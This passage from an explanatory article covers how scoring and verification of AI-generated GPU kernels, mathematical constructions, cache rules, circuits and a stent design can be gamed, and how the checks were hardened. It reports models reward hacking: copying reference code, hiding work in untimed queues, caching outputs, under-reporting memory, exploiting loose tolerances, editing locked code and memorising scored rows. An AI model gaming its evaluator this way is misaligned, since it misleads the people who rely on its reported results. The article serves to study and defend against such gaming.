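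One case shows how hard it is to be sure that the timed run includes the computation. An agent recorded a sequence of GPU operations for later replay, a standard way to save time. One library's code did not account for the recording, so its kernel ran normally during the first pass and left correct results in the output. The recording was empty, so every timed replay finished very quickly without doing any work, and the correct results from the first pass were still there. An agent could produce this by accident, and the evaluator would give it the same score as if it were deliberate.

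KernelBench's tasks also had faults. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announces a repaired version, reports that dozens of tasks ran for only microseconds. At that scale, the fixed time needed to start a kernel can exceed the computation time, so the speedup is a poor measure of the kernel itself. The lab enlarged one task so that it ran for 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013, and aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds across the tasks.

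Other tasks had answers that never changed. One example is the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns *n* numbers into *n* probabilities. The probabilities add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that ignores its input and writes 1/*n* is correct for every input, so random testing cannot expose it. Lange, Sun and colleagues give a similar case, in which a kernel hard-coded a value of 1 and ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference. METR had removed 43 tasks from KernelBench for this and other faults. The lab kept most of them and repaired what it could.

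Each original task also used only one input size, so a kernel could score highly and still fail on every other size.

### Speeds the hardware rules out

A GPU can't process data faster than its memory delivers them. Suppose a kernel has to double each of a billion numbers, and each number takes up four bytes. It must read 4 gigabytes and write 4 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so the least possible time is

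8 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 0.001 s, or 1 millisecond.

Suppose the PyTorch version takes 2 milliseconds and no kernel can run in less than 1 millisecond. A reported tenfold speedup would mean a run time of 0.2 milliseconds, so the engineer can reject it without reading the code.

Arithmetic sets a second limit. The full rule takes whichever is larger:

*T*_min = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bandwidth).

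The Stanford lab works this out for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic determines the minimum time. Real kernels rarely get near that minimum, and the lab advises a closer look at any that do.

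Lin, Modi and colleagues build the limit into the score. With *T*_b for the time of an already optimised baseline and *T*_k for the candidate's time, the score is

*S* = 1 / (1 + (*T*_k − *T*_min) / (*T*_b − *T*_min)).

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. A time below the limit triggers a review instead of a record score. This catches false speedups large enough to beat the limit, but not smaller ones. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a gamed kernel that reports 60 scores 0.83 and triggers no review.

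Hari and colleagues checked their own agents' kernels in three ways. They compared each kernel's speed with the hardware limit, had an LLM review the kernel against a description of the necessary work, and scanned for programs that only called PyTorch functions. The hardware limit seldom caught anything, because most gamed kernels were too slow to exceed it. The LLM reviewer caught far more. For one agent using GPT-5.2, the mean speedup was 5.34 before filtering and 2.85 after.

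The limit can also raise a false alarm. *SOL-ExecBench* computes it from the sizes of the arrays, not their contents. Suppose one of the two matrices above is diagonal, meaning that every entry off the diagonal is zero. The product then only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. A kernel that does this has to move about 67 megabytes, which takes 0.02 milliseconds on the H100, so it can legitimately run almost seven times faster than the 0.138-millisecond limit. An apparently impossible speed therefore means that either the kernel or the estimate of the work is wrong.

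### A bug that scored 104 times

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel exploit that could have arisen without anyone designing it. The company's own agent was working on a KernelBench task on an AMD MI300X GPU. The agent combined three operations in one kernel: multiplication by a large matrix of weights, random deletion of some values, and a softmax over 16,384 numbers. The kernel finished in 0.020 milliseconds, 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch.

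The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of the chip's fast shared memory, 256 more than the hardware has. The version of AMD's software on the test machine let it launch anyway. The kernel then read and wrote memory that held no valid data, and returned garbage.

The garbage output passed because the evaluator's tolerance was too loose for the task. With 16,384 probabilities that add up to 1, a typical correct value is about 0.00006. The evaluator allowed an error of 0.001, about 16 times that value, so an output of all zeros would probably have passed too.

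Wafer's team noticed the problem only because the number looked wrong. They reran their existing checks by hand, and the kernel still passed. The calculation from the last section would have shown that the result was impossible. Reading the weights alone, which take up 1.07 gigabytes, would need at least 0.13 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes per second, and the MI300X's memory is slower, so no kernel could have achieved a speedup of more than about 16 times.

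To catch this, Wafer ran the kernel several times on identical inputs and required the outputs to match bit for bit. The faulty kernel fails because the contents of the invalid memory it reads change between runs. Checking only that the score was reproducible would not have caught it, since the kernel got the same score every time. The bitwise check also rejects some legitimate kernels, whose last digits vary because they add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish. It misses faulty kernels when the invalid memory holds the same values on every run.

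The account gives no sign that the model meant to cheat. Overshooting a memory limit by 256 bytes is an ordinary programming mistake, and the same kernel crashes on newer AMD software. On the older software, the mistake gave the kernel the highest score, so a search that kept the fastest passing kernel would have chosen this one and built on it.

### Training a model on speedups

When a model is trained with speedup as the reward, an exploit can spread beyond the descendants of the candidate program that first used it, because training changes the model that writes every later candidate.

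Baronio and colleagues trained language models to write kernels with the score

*S* = 0.3 + *T*_baseline / *T*_kernel

for a correct kernel and zero for an incorrect one. Their early experiments used a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that could rarely write a correct kernel. It learned to copy the PyTorch reference, or to wrap a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed.

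The training method explains why copying took hold. For each task it samples 16 answers, subtracts their average score from each and divides by their standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces each answer. Suppose 15 answers are honest failures that score 0, and one copies the reference. The copy is exactly as fast as the baseline, so it scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The average is 0.081 and the standard deviation 0.315, which gives the copy a value of

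(1.3 − 0.081) / 0.315 ≈ 3.9.

If the other 15 programs in a group of 16 fail, a program with no speedup receives the strongest reinforcement any answer in the group can get.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, which solved some tasks legitimately, so training had successes to reinforce. On tasks that combine several operations, the model still took a shortcut by rewriting the operations that took little computation and leaving the demanding ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The team then gave zero to any answer that contained PyTorch's ready-made functions or certain Python keywords used in the earlier tricks. The finished model, Kevin, solved 82% of 100 new tasks, up from 56% before training. With 128 attempts per task, its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10, a real gain but far below the tenfold claims.

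In *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model learned to exploit the way KernelBench measured speed. KernelBench timed only the main queue of GPU work, so the model put computation in other queues. Of its 250 kernels, 82 (32.8%) did this, and the measured average speedup was 18-fold. The team changed the evaluator to wait for every queue to finish. The model also made the tasks smaller and cached results under the input's memory address.

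Li, Sun and colleagues added a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to inspect any sudden jump in reward, and it recognised over 60% of the hacks. They also capped the standardised reward at 1.5, so an outlier like the 3.9 above would count for less than half as much. The cap reduces how quickly the model learns an exploit but doesn't reverse the learning, because a kernel that games the test still gets a higher reward than an honest attempt that fails.

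After these repairs, they report an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The average is higher because of a few very large values. Two speedups, of 120 and 64, make up almost a quarter of the total, and without them the average would be about 2.4. The median is a better guide to the speedup the model achieves on a typical kernel.

Later projects check a program's code as well as its speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) first analyses which parts of a program can run. It then uses an LLM to look for known kinds of hacking, with an extra category for new kinds.

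### Live competitions

Benchmarks have a fixed set of agents, whereas public competitions have people and agents who can read the evaluator's code and try again after every rejection. *KernelBot* is an online platform that hosts such competitions and publishes all submissions at the end of each one.

Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a three-layer filter for the platform in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. Fixed rules from experts reject known tricks, a cautious version of the hardware limit rejects impossible times, and an LLM judge with tools examines the code for new tricks. When the judge is confident that it has found one, the team adds a fixed rule for it, which takes little compute to run and is easy to check.

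Over 32 days, the platform received 182,798 submissions for three AMD competitions. Hacks were found in 4,889 of the 141,800 submissions (3.45%) made before KernelGuard was introduced, and in 152 of the 40,998 (0.37%) made afterwards. The fall is large, but the comparison is between two periods rather than two groups. Some participants may have stopped trying to hack once rejections began, and others may have run out of ideas. Neither count includes hacks that escaped every layer.

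Agents can also win such contests without cheating. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, entered kernels written entirely by agents in a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference and took first place in one track and third in another.

There is still no standard set of defences. A table in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), current to 9 November 2026, lists the safeguards in kernel-writing systems. These safeguards range from rules that a person enforces to verifier rules added after each failure. The table lists none for some systems, including AlphaEvolve.

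### Cheating or good engineering?

The diagonal matrix multiplication in the hardware example is a real KernelBench task. Its reference program builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and multiplies it by the second matrix. For an *N* × *N* diagonal matrix and an *N* × *M* matrix, this takes about *N*²*M* multiplications, whereas scaling each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry takes *NM*. Li, Sun and colleagues present this shortcut as a discovery by their model, with a 64-fold speedup. Lange, Sun and colleagues also found it, with a 51-fold speedup, and list the task as contaminated because the reference was so inefficient.

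Both can be right, depending on the intended objective. The shortcut gives the right answer for every diagonal matrix, so it is excellent engineering if the aim is to make a user's program faster. But if the aim is to measure how well a model writes kernels, a 64-fold speedup from skipping unnecessary work on zeros is misleading.

Calling an existing library raises the same question. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains fast matrix routines that specialists have tuned for years, and most engineers would readily use it. The Stanford lab counts using it as reward hacking because KernelBench asks for new CUDA code. *SOL-ExecBench* accepts cuBLAS. Hari and colleagues consider programs made only of library calls valid, but exclude them because their study is about custom kernels. Hari and several co-authors also worked on *SOL-ExecBench*, so the difference reflects the purpose of each study more than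 a disagreement about whether calling a library is dishonest.

Whether library-only programs are counted can change the reported speedup considerably. For one agent using GPT-5-mini, the mean speedup was 1.27 without them and 2.28 with them, and the second figure is the relevant one for someone who wants fast software.

| What the kernel does | If the objective is a faster program | If the objective is to measure kernel-writing skill |
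|---|---|---|
| Calls a tuned library | Good engineering | Does not count |
| Skips multiplications by zero | Good engineering | A flaw in the task |
| Stores a processed copy of the model's weights | Fine if the weights never change, wrong during training | Depends on the task's rules |
| Uses 16-bit arithmetic for a 32-bit task | Fine if the results stay accurate enough | Fair only if the baseline may do so too |
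| Returns an answer stored from an earlier run | Gaming | Gaming |

A rule on libraries has to specify which uses are allowed. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, forbids passing the whole task to an existing implementation but allows low-level building blocks inside the candidate's own kernel. It also credits speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the processor.

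Such checks are still needed when the agent is told not to game the score. Hari and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini experiments with prompts that forbade both gaming and library-only answers. Across four versions of the agent, library-only attempts fell from 536 to 95, but gamed attempts rose from 97 to 126. The instruction about libraries was easier to follow, perhaps because it was more specific.

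Lower precision is the hardest case, because the damage depends on the data. Modern GPUs have much faster circuits for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones, so a kernel can run much faster by converting its inputs to 16 bits, doing the computation and converting the result back. A standard 16-bit number has about three significant digits and can't exceed 65,504. The lost digits may make no difference in a network that only has to rank a few likely words, but in a long simulation the rounding errors can build up, and one large intermediate value can overflow. Tests that use random inputs close to zero might not reveal either problem.

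*SOL-ExecBench* permits lower precision if the output has the same number format as the input and meets a tight tolerance. This rule is sensible, but it makes the tolerance part of the objective, and a tolerance larger than the answers, as in the Wafer case, can let wrong outputs pass. The speed comparison also has to be fair. A 16-bit kernel may beat a 32-bit baseline only because of its number format, so *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) also gives the baseline a faster, less precise format.

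## Checking algorithms and circuits found by search

Kernel tests allow small rounding errors. A mathematical construction has to meet its conditions exactly, so even a tiny error can invalidate a record. But exact arithmetic or a proof can often settle whether a construction is valid.

### A score better than the proven optimum

Georgiev and colleagues say that the quality of AlphaEvolve's results depends critically on the choice of verifier, their word for the evaluator. Some verifiers drew the search towards trivial solutions. Others contained approximations that the search could exploit, or relied on answers from cheap and unreliable LLMs. The clearest case is a problem about triangles in networks, because mathematicians already knew the best possible answer.

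A graph is a set of points with links between some of the pairs. Its edge density, *ρ*, is the share of pairs that are linked, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three points are linked to each other. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density, *C*(*ρ*), in very large graphs. Up to *ρ* = 1/2 the answer is zero, because the points can be split into two halves with links only between the halves. Above 1/2, some triangles are unavoidable. Alexander Razborov proved what the exact minimum is. Plotted against *ρ*, it forms a series of arcs that bulge upwards between *ρ* = 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

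The experiment went wrong as follows:

1. Each program returned 100 lists of numbers. The evaluator turned every list into a graph, calculated its two densities and plotted them as a point.
2. It joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, which AlphaEvolve had to make as small as possible.
3. The area fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which no set of real graphs can achieve.
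4. All 100 points were valid, but the lines between them were not. AlphaEvolve had placed the points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

For example, the lowest triangle density is 0 at *ρ* = 1/2 and 0.222 at *ρ* = 2/3. A straight line between these points gives 0.111 at the midpoint, *ρ* = 7/12. Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119 there, so the evaluator was giving credit for graphs that can't exist.

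To correct the score, Georgiev and colleagues used two simple facts. Removing links never creates triangles, and adding links raises the triangle density by at most three times the rise in edge density. A graph with densities *ρ*₁ and *t*₁ therefore proves that

*C*(*ρ*) ≤ *t*₁ for *ρ* ≤ *ρ*₁, and *C*(*ρ*) ≤ *t*₁ + 3(*ρ* − *ρ*₁) for *ρ* > *ρ*₁.

The new score is the area under the lowest of these limits. With graphs only at 1/2 and 2/3, the limit at 7/12 is 0.222, and the search can lower it only by finding a real graph that does better. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. The new score is still an approximation, but its errors can only make a candidate's score worse, so the search gains nothing by making them larger.

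AlphaEvolve's prompt left out what the lists of numbers represented, so the model probably didn't plan a false claim about graphs. The researchers noticed the fault because the score beat a proven optimum. If the problem had been unsolved, they could have mistaken the score for a new record.

### Replacing samples and rounding with exact checks

On the first problem of the project, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. It could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the way the evaluator calculated integrals.

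Irregular functions can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by sampling it at every multiple of 0.01. The function sin²(100π*x*) is zero at every sampled point, so the program reports an area of zero, although the function's average height is 1/2. Sampling more finely fixes the error for this function, but one that oscillates faster could still cause it.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. This closes the gap because the area under a step function is a finite sum. The function's overlap with a shifted copy of itself changes linearly as the shift moves from one multiple of the step width to the next. The smallest overlap must therefore occur at one of those multiples, and a program can check them all.

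Rounding can also make a score wrong. Standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0 instead of 1. If a score depends on whether a polynomial is positive, rounding errors in large terms that nearly cancel can produce the wrong sign. For one such problem, the team compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used rational arithmetic, which stores fractions exactly. An engineer could use the fast verifier during the search and the exact one on the leading candidates, but if those candidates turn out to be exploits, most of the search has been wasted.

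Exact arithmetic can also limit what a search can find. One problem counts how often given numbers of points and lines meet, and floating-point numbers can't establish whether a point lies exactly on a line. The team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements can't satisfy these restrictions, so this search could never find them.

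An approximate answer can sometimes be used to prove that an exact one exists. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The score was the total overlap between spheres, and rounding made it hard to reach exactly zero. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results could prove that a nearby arrangement had no overlap at all.

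A small error is weaker evidence that a solution is correct if the search can reach solutions where the arithmetic is inaccurate. In another problem, each of seven infinitely long cylinders had to touch all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where rounding errors matter more, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie within a cube 100 units wide. With this limit, the error fell to about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders but never below 0.003 for eight.

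A guaranteed lower limit can be more useful than a higher estimate. AlphaEvolve designed a solid object, with an estimated volume of 1.84, that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. The team divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, which gave a volume of at least 1.81. The best earlier design had an estimated volume of 1.77, so more than half of the improvement remained under the stricter count.

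Testing finitely many cases cannot establish that a construction works for infinitely many. AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. It scored each construction on many prime numbers. Deep Think, another Google system, then derived a formula for the sets' size, which the team compared with the measured sizes. For a three-dimensional construction, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that the program Lean could check. The four-dimensional proof used more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for AlphaProof at the time, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

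### Fifty cache rules that under-reported their memory

A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, and when it is full, a rule decides which item to remove. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 write such rules in an evolutionary search of 50 rounds. The evaluator ran each rule on ten recorded workloads in a simulator, libCacheSim. It compared the share of requests that missed the cache with the share under FIFO ("first in, first out"), which removes the item that has been there longest.

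A rule can store data about each item, such as how often programs have requested it. This data also takes up memory, so each rule has to report how many bytes it uses per item, and the simulator uses this figure to decide whether another item fits. All fifty rules reported too few bytes. The evaluator scored some rules found by the search as 3% to 5.1% better than FIFO.

This comparison is unsound. Suppose a cache has a million bytes, every item takes up 100 bytes, and a rule uses 40 bytes of notes per item but reports 16.

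| | Bytes counted per item | Items admitted | Memory really used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report | 140 | 7,142 | 1.00 million bytes |
| Under-report | 116 | 8,620 | 1.21 million bytes |

The rule gets to keep 21% more items in the cache than the limit allows, while FIFO has to stay within the limit. A larger cache usually catches more requests even if the rule is no better, so one can't tell from the score how much of the gain came from better decisions. Subtracting a standard correction wouldn't work, because the excess depends on item size. If the items are 4,000 bytes each, the same false report admits only 0.6% more of them. The only reliable remedy is to correct the report and run the test again.

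The fault can also distort the ranking of the fifty rules, because some may under-report by more than others. A rule that keeps 80 bytes of notes and reports 16 gets more uncounted memory than one that keeps 24 and reports 16, so the search can favour rules with larger notes.

*Vulcan* gives two conflicting accounts of this experiment. The one above is from the appendix. In the main text, several of the rules under-reported, including the best one, and after manual corrections the best rule beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%. This second account suggests that the search did find real improvements, so the accounting fault doesn't prove that the rules were useless, though it makes the original 3% to 5.1% impossible to interpret.

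Dwivedula and colleagues describe the under-reporting as reward hacking. The appendix says selection can't explain why the under-reporting first appeared, since there was no honest rule to select against. The model probably misunderstood the reporting requirement from the start, and later rules may have copied the mistake from earlier ones. An ordinary programming error became an exploit, as it did with Wafer's faulty kernel.

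The team repeated the search with Claude Code, an agent that could read the simulator's code and run tests. According to the appendix, the ten rules it produced did not exploit the memory report, and the evaluator measured gains of 36.4% to 46.8%. But several, including the best, overwrote data they were only allowed to read. The second-best could release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. The simulator has two ways of removing an item, and the evaluator used only one, so the faulty code never ran.

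The *Vulcan* system avoids these faults by giving the model less to write. The model supplies a short function that ranks the items or calculates a value, while trusted code stores the data and manages the cache. The function must be written in Anvil, a restricted language with no pointers, recursion or unbounded loops. Every valid Anvil program is guaranteed to finish and can't corrupt or leak memory.

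Restricting a search too much can prevent it from finding anything new. In one test, the model could only choose among eight items preselected by LRU, a standard rule that removes the least recently used item. The best result beat FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, almost the same as LRU alone, which beat it by 0.04% to 7.53%. With *Vulcan*'s wider choice of statistics, some specialised rules had half as many misses as the rules they were compared with.

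### Perfect scores on weak tests

In some searches, the researcher builds the test cases, the simulator and the score together, and a fault in any of them can produce a perfect result. Bérczi (2026) gives an unusually open account of this in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*. Bérczi studies singularities, the points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove them through a series of transformations called blow-ups. To prove that the series ends, they use a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that must keep falling but can't fall for ever. Nobody knows a general ranking function for the number systems in Bérczi's study.

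Bérczi wrote a simplified simulator that describes each stage with 26 numbers and runs for at most 30 steps. AlphaEvolve wrote functions that turn these numbers into a rank. The evaluator counted a violation if the best rank so far did not improve within five steps, and added penalties for other faults.

Some early functions cheated by using signals that revealed how much time had passed, such as the number of geometric pieces the blow-ups had created. A function that returns 1,000 minus the number of steps falls at every step, but it doesn't measure whether the singularity is getting simpler. Bérczi then gave the functions only the 26 numbers and ran each one twice on the same input to check that the outputs matched.

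This check catches random numbers and hidden counters, but it can't detect an input that grows with time. One of the 26 numbers adds up the contributions of earlier blow-ups, and all three winning functions use it. Bérczi argues that real methods for removing singularities also carry information about earlier steps in this way. That is a fair defence, but a perfect score can't show whether a function uses the number for its mathematical meaning or only because it grows with time.

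The perfect scores came after Bérczi had narrowed the task. On a broad set of singularities, the best function solved only 14 cases. On 71 cases from a single family, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations. A second version, whose rank was a list of five whole numbers, also solved all 71. Such lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first number that differs.

GPT-5.2 Pro then found an equation outside the 71 cases on which the second version failed. The second number in the rank fell to 915 early on and later rose to 999. The third and fourth numbers were improving, but they no longer counted. This failure was overfitting to the 71 cases rather than gaming. Bérczi added this equation and other difficult ones to make a set of 100, and about four hours later AlphaEvolve found a function that solved all of them. Bérczi appropriately presents the result as a conjecture,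 since the next counterexample may lie outside the 100.

Measures that the search didn't optimise can also show that a score overstates performance. In a search at Google for monitoring classifiers, reported in January 2026, results on separate metrics lagged behind those on the optimised ones. Such a lag can have more than one cause. For example, if a search rewards a classifier for catching more harmful messages, the winner may just flag more messages overall. It would then raise more false alarms, even if its gain in detection carried over fully to new messages.

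### What a circuit's score measures

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit in code. A synthesis tool translates the code into logic gates, the basic components that combine ones and zeros. It also estimates the circuit's power use, its area on the chip, and its delay, which is the time a signal takes to travel along the slowest path. An LLM can rewrite the code and receive a score based on all three.

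One possible score for a circuit multiplies its power, area and delay. If a new circuit uses 10% less power and 20% less area but has a 5% longer delay, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.756 of the old value, an apparent improvement of 24%. But if the old circuit was only just fast enough for the chip's clock, the new one is too slow to use. In that case, delay should have a fixed maximum instead of being part of the product.

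The score is also meaningless if the new circuit computes the wrong function, and random tests are a poor way to check. For example, a circuit might be meant to report whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Two random numbers match about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a circuit that always answers "not equal" has a 99.98% chance of passing a million random tests. That circuit needs no logic gates, so no other circuit could beat its score for power, area and delay.

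Testing every input would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests per second. The two numbers have 64 bits in total, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

Formal equivalence checking covers all these inputs without trying them one by one. A program connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and writes a logical formula for the condition that their outputs differ. A solver then either proves that no input meets this condition or returns one that does as a counterexample. For the faulty circuit above, it could return two zeros, which are equal. The solver may not finish in a reasonable time on some circuits, such as large multipliers, and the evaluator should count an unfinished check as a failure, like any other missing result.

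A correct circuit can still get too much credit if the synthesis tool is weak. Suppose the original code describes the logic

(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*),

which takes three gates if the tool translates it literally. An agent rewrites it as

*a* and (*b* or *c*),

which gives the same answers with two gates. With the weak tool, this looks like a saving of a third. A better tool makes the same simplification by itself, so both versions end up with two gates and the agent has contributed nothing. The weak tool inflates the gain in the same way as the wasteful PyTorch references did for kernels. A search that uses it may spend most of its effort on rewriting that a chip designer's normal software would do anyway.

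ARES, a system from July 2026, addresses both problems. It uses formal equivalence checking to catch differences that random inputs miss, and a commercial synthesis tool to avoid giving the agent credit for routine simplifications. Neither safeguard replaces the other, because a much smaller circuit may be wrong and an equivalent one may be no better than the original.

### When the specification is incomplete

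A formal check guarantees only what the specification requires. If the specification for a sorting circuit requires only that the output be in ascending order, a circuit that always outputs zeros meets it, and a proof of this would be correct. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Equivalence checking avoids this mistake because the original circuit defines the right output for every input. But it also preserves the original's faults. If the original adds two sensor readings in eight bits, which can only hold values up to 255, then 200 plus 100 comes out as 44, and a smaller circuit must also return 44 to pass. The check also doesn't cover properties that the comparison leaves out. For example, two encryption circuits can have identical outputs even though one reveals the secret key through its power use.

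Engineers often tell the checker to ignore inputs that should never occur, because this allows smaller circuits. The search may exploit any of these assumptions. If an engineer states that a sensor never reads above 100, the search will gain by removing the logic for higher readings. The proof remains valid, but the chip fails if the sensor reads 101.

In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve had to cover an *n* × *n* grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only values of *n* that are perfect squares, such as 36. Its program was optimal for those values and unreliable for others. A proof covering only perfect squares would not have revealed the failures at other sizes.

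In another experiment, correct calculations gave the wrong impression of what happens with larger numbers. AlphaEvolve built sets of numbers with few distinct sums and products, and for primes around a billion the sets slightly beat a known rate of growth. The team later concluded that this advantage came from the small size of the sets and would become negligible as they grew. Likewise, a proof that Bérczi's function always works in the simplified simulator would not automatically apply to real singularities.

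Formal checks are still among the strongest safeguards for this kind of search. With them, the engineer does not have to guess which of thousands of candidates might fail on which inputs, and only has to examine the specification. A sorting circuit's specification has just two requirements, but a complete processor's may be so long that it contains errors of its own.

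## Fixing the objective, the limits and the evaluator before the search

Brenner and colleagues added each limit to their solar-structure search only after the search had exploited its absence, and then had to search again. Engineers can set many of these limits before the search, when fixing an omission requires only an edit. The steps below are in order, although tolerances usually need rechecking once the engineer knows the noise level.

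| Step | What to choose | What it costs | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended objective in words | What the design is for and what it must not lose | Time to agree with the people who will use it | Users reject a top scorer that broke no rule |
| 2. List what the score omits | Which loads, parts and effects to look for | Expert time, and the list is never complete | Winners share an odd feature |
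| 3. Turn omissions into hard limits | A pass-or-fail bound for each | Some good designs fail | A ratio improves only because its denominator grew |
| 4. Fix tolerances | How far a reading may miss a limit | The search uses up the slack | The winner passes only with the tolerance |
| 5. Decide how failures count | The result of a crash, a timeout or a missing reading | Some honest candidates lose to software faults | The best score equals a default value |
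| 6. Measure the noise | How many times to rebuild the starting design | A few evaluations | Late gains are smaller than the change from a rebuild |
| 7. Isolate the evaluator | What the agent may read, edit and run | Slower runs, and less information for the agent | Scores drop sharply in a clean copy of the set-up |
| 8. Attack the evaluator | How much effort to put into breaking it | Computing time, and patches that reject honest work | A candidate that does nothing passes |

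In their stent redesign, for example, Starostina and colleagues fixed most of these choices in writing before the main run and reported where they fell short.

### Writing the objective and the limits

A balloon expands the stent inside the blood vessel, forcing open the 60 bends in its zigzag struts. Magnesium alloys stretch less before they fail than the alloys in permanent stents, so the stent's survival depends largely on the strain in these bends. The team wanted to reduce this strain with a stent that still holds the vessel open as wide, shortens no more as it expands, and uses no more metal.

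The team chose as its score the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's bends, which it calls *Q*, rather than the highest strain anywhere, because a single peak depends heavily on details of the simulation. Three fixed points stop the simulated stent from sliding or turning, and they put an artificial load on the six bends next to them. When the team moved these points to another ring of the same stent, the strain in the most strained bend fell by 10%, while *Q* fell by only 1.4%. *Q* can miss the most strained bend, so the team checked that bend separately. It also recorded a version of *Q* without the six artificially loaded bends.

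An early trial showed how the fixed points could mislead a model. The team gave GPT-6 Astra the results for the original stent, with all the physics terms replaced by neutral names, and asked for one better design. The model moved a link away from a bend beside a fixed point. This avoided the artificial load but did not lower *Q*, and the stent shortened by 66% more. When told what the part was, the same model proposed struts of uniform width, which lowered *Q* by 7.5%. Each prompt was run only once, so this is only an illustration, but it is a reason to tell the model what the part does.

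Instructions to the agent can also discourage gaming. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading coding agents worked in identical scoring loops on data about Quran recitation. One gave up some of its score to keep its program general, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. A paragraph telling the agents about a held-out test ended the memorising. It may have worked more as a warning than as an explanation, because it told the agents that they would be checked as well as what the goal was.

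The prompt should also specify which code the model must not change. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, parts of the program were locked, but the default prompt asked for improvements without mentioning the markers around the editable part. A winning program from late in the search had altered locked code, so the researchers discarded it and reported an earlier one. An automatic check that the locked code matched the original would have rejected it immediately.

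For the stent, the team turned the written aim into limits. A design counts only if it meets all of them:

- Its average inner diameter, after the balloon has gone and the metal has sprung back, is at least 21.249 mm, which is 0.01 mm less than the original's.
- It shortens by at most 1.3605 mm, which is 0.03 mm more than the original.
- It contains no more metal than the original, 229.19 mm³.
- It is at most 41 mm long before expansion.
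- It obeys the rules that keep it buildable, such as a minimum width of 0.57 mm at the bends.

The limit on shortening is in millimetres because of another early trial. Three of the model's first answers came from prompts that identified the part as a stent, and two of those answers made it longer. A percentage limit would accept a worse result from a longer stent, because it would allow more millimetres of shortening. The original is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. At the same percentage, a 41 mm stent could shorten by 1.41 mm.

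Engineers often subtract a penalty when a design violates a limit instead of disqualifying it, but a large enough gain can then outweigh the penalty. The bracket that saved 140 g but reached 520 megapascals (MPa) in its thin neck could still win this way, even if the evaluator measured stress everywhere. With a penalty of 0.1 points for every MPa above 150, it would lose 37 points and score 103, well ahead of the sound design's 60. A hard limit of 150 MPa would reject the bracket however much weight it saved.

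Some omissions are hard to rule out with limits set in advance, but the evaluator can still record them. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the researchers had to rerun programs to find those that had skipped most of the task. The paper notes that storing one number per candidate, its coverage of the task, would have made these reruns unnecessary.

### Setting tolerances and measuring noise

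A limit with no tolerance rejects some sound designs by chance, because simulated readings vary slightly. The stent team allowed 0.03 mm on the shortening, since moving the three fixed points had changed it by 0.028 mm. This tolerance was too small: rebuilding and remeshing the same design changes the shortening by more than that. The team therefore had to judge every design by three limits: the original design's exact value, that value plus the tolerance, and a looser limit of 1.5305 mm that allows for the variation from rebuilding. The best design of the first round, which lowered *Q* by 24%, shortened by 1.44 mm and passed only the loosest limit. The final winner shortens by 1.20 mm and passes all three.

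If σ is the scatter of a reading from one build to the next, the difference between two builds has a scatter of √2 · σ. The team took twice that as the smallest difference that counts:

noise = 2√2 · σ.

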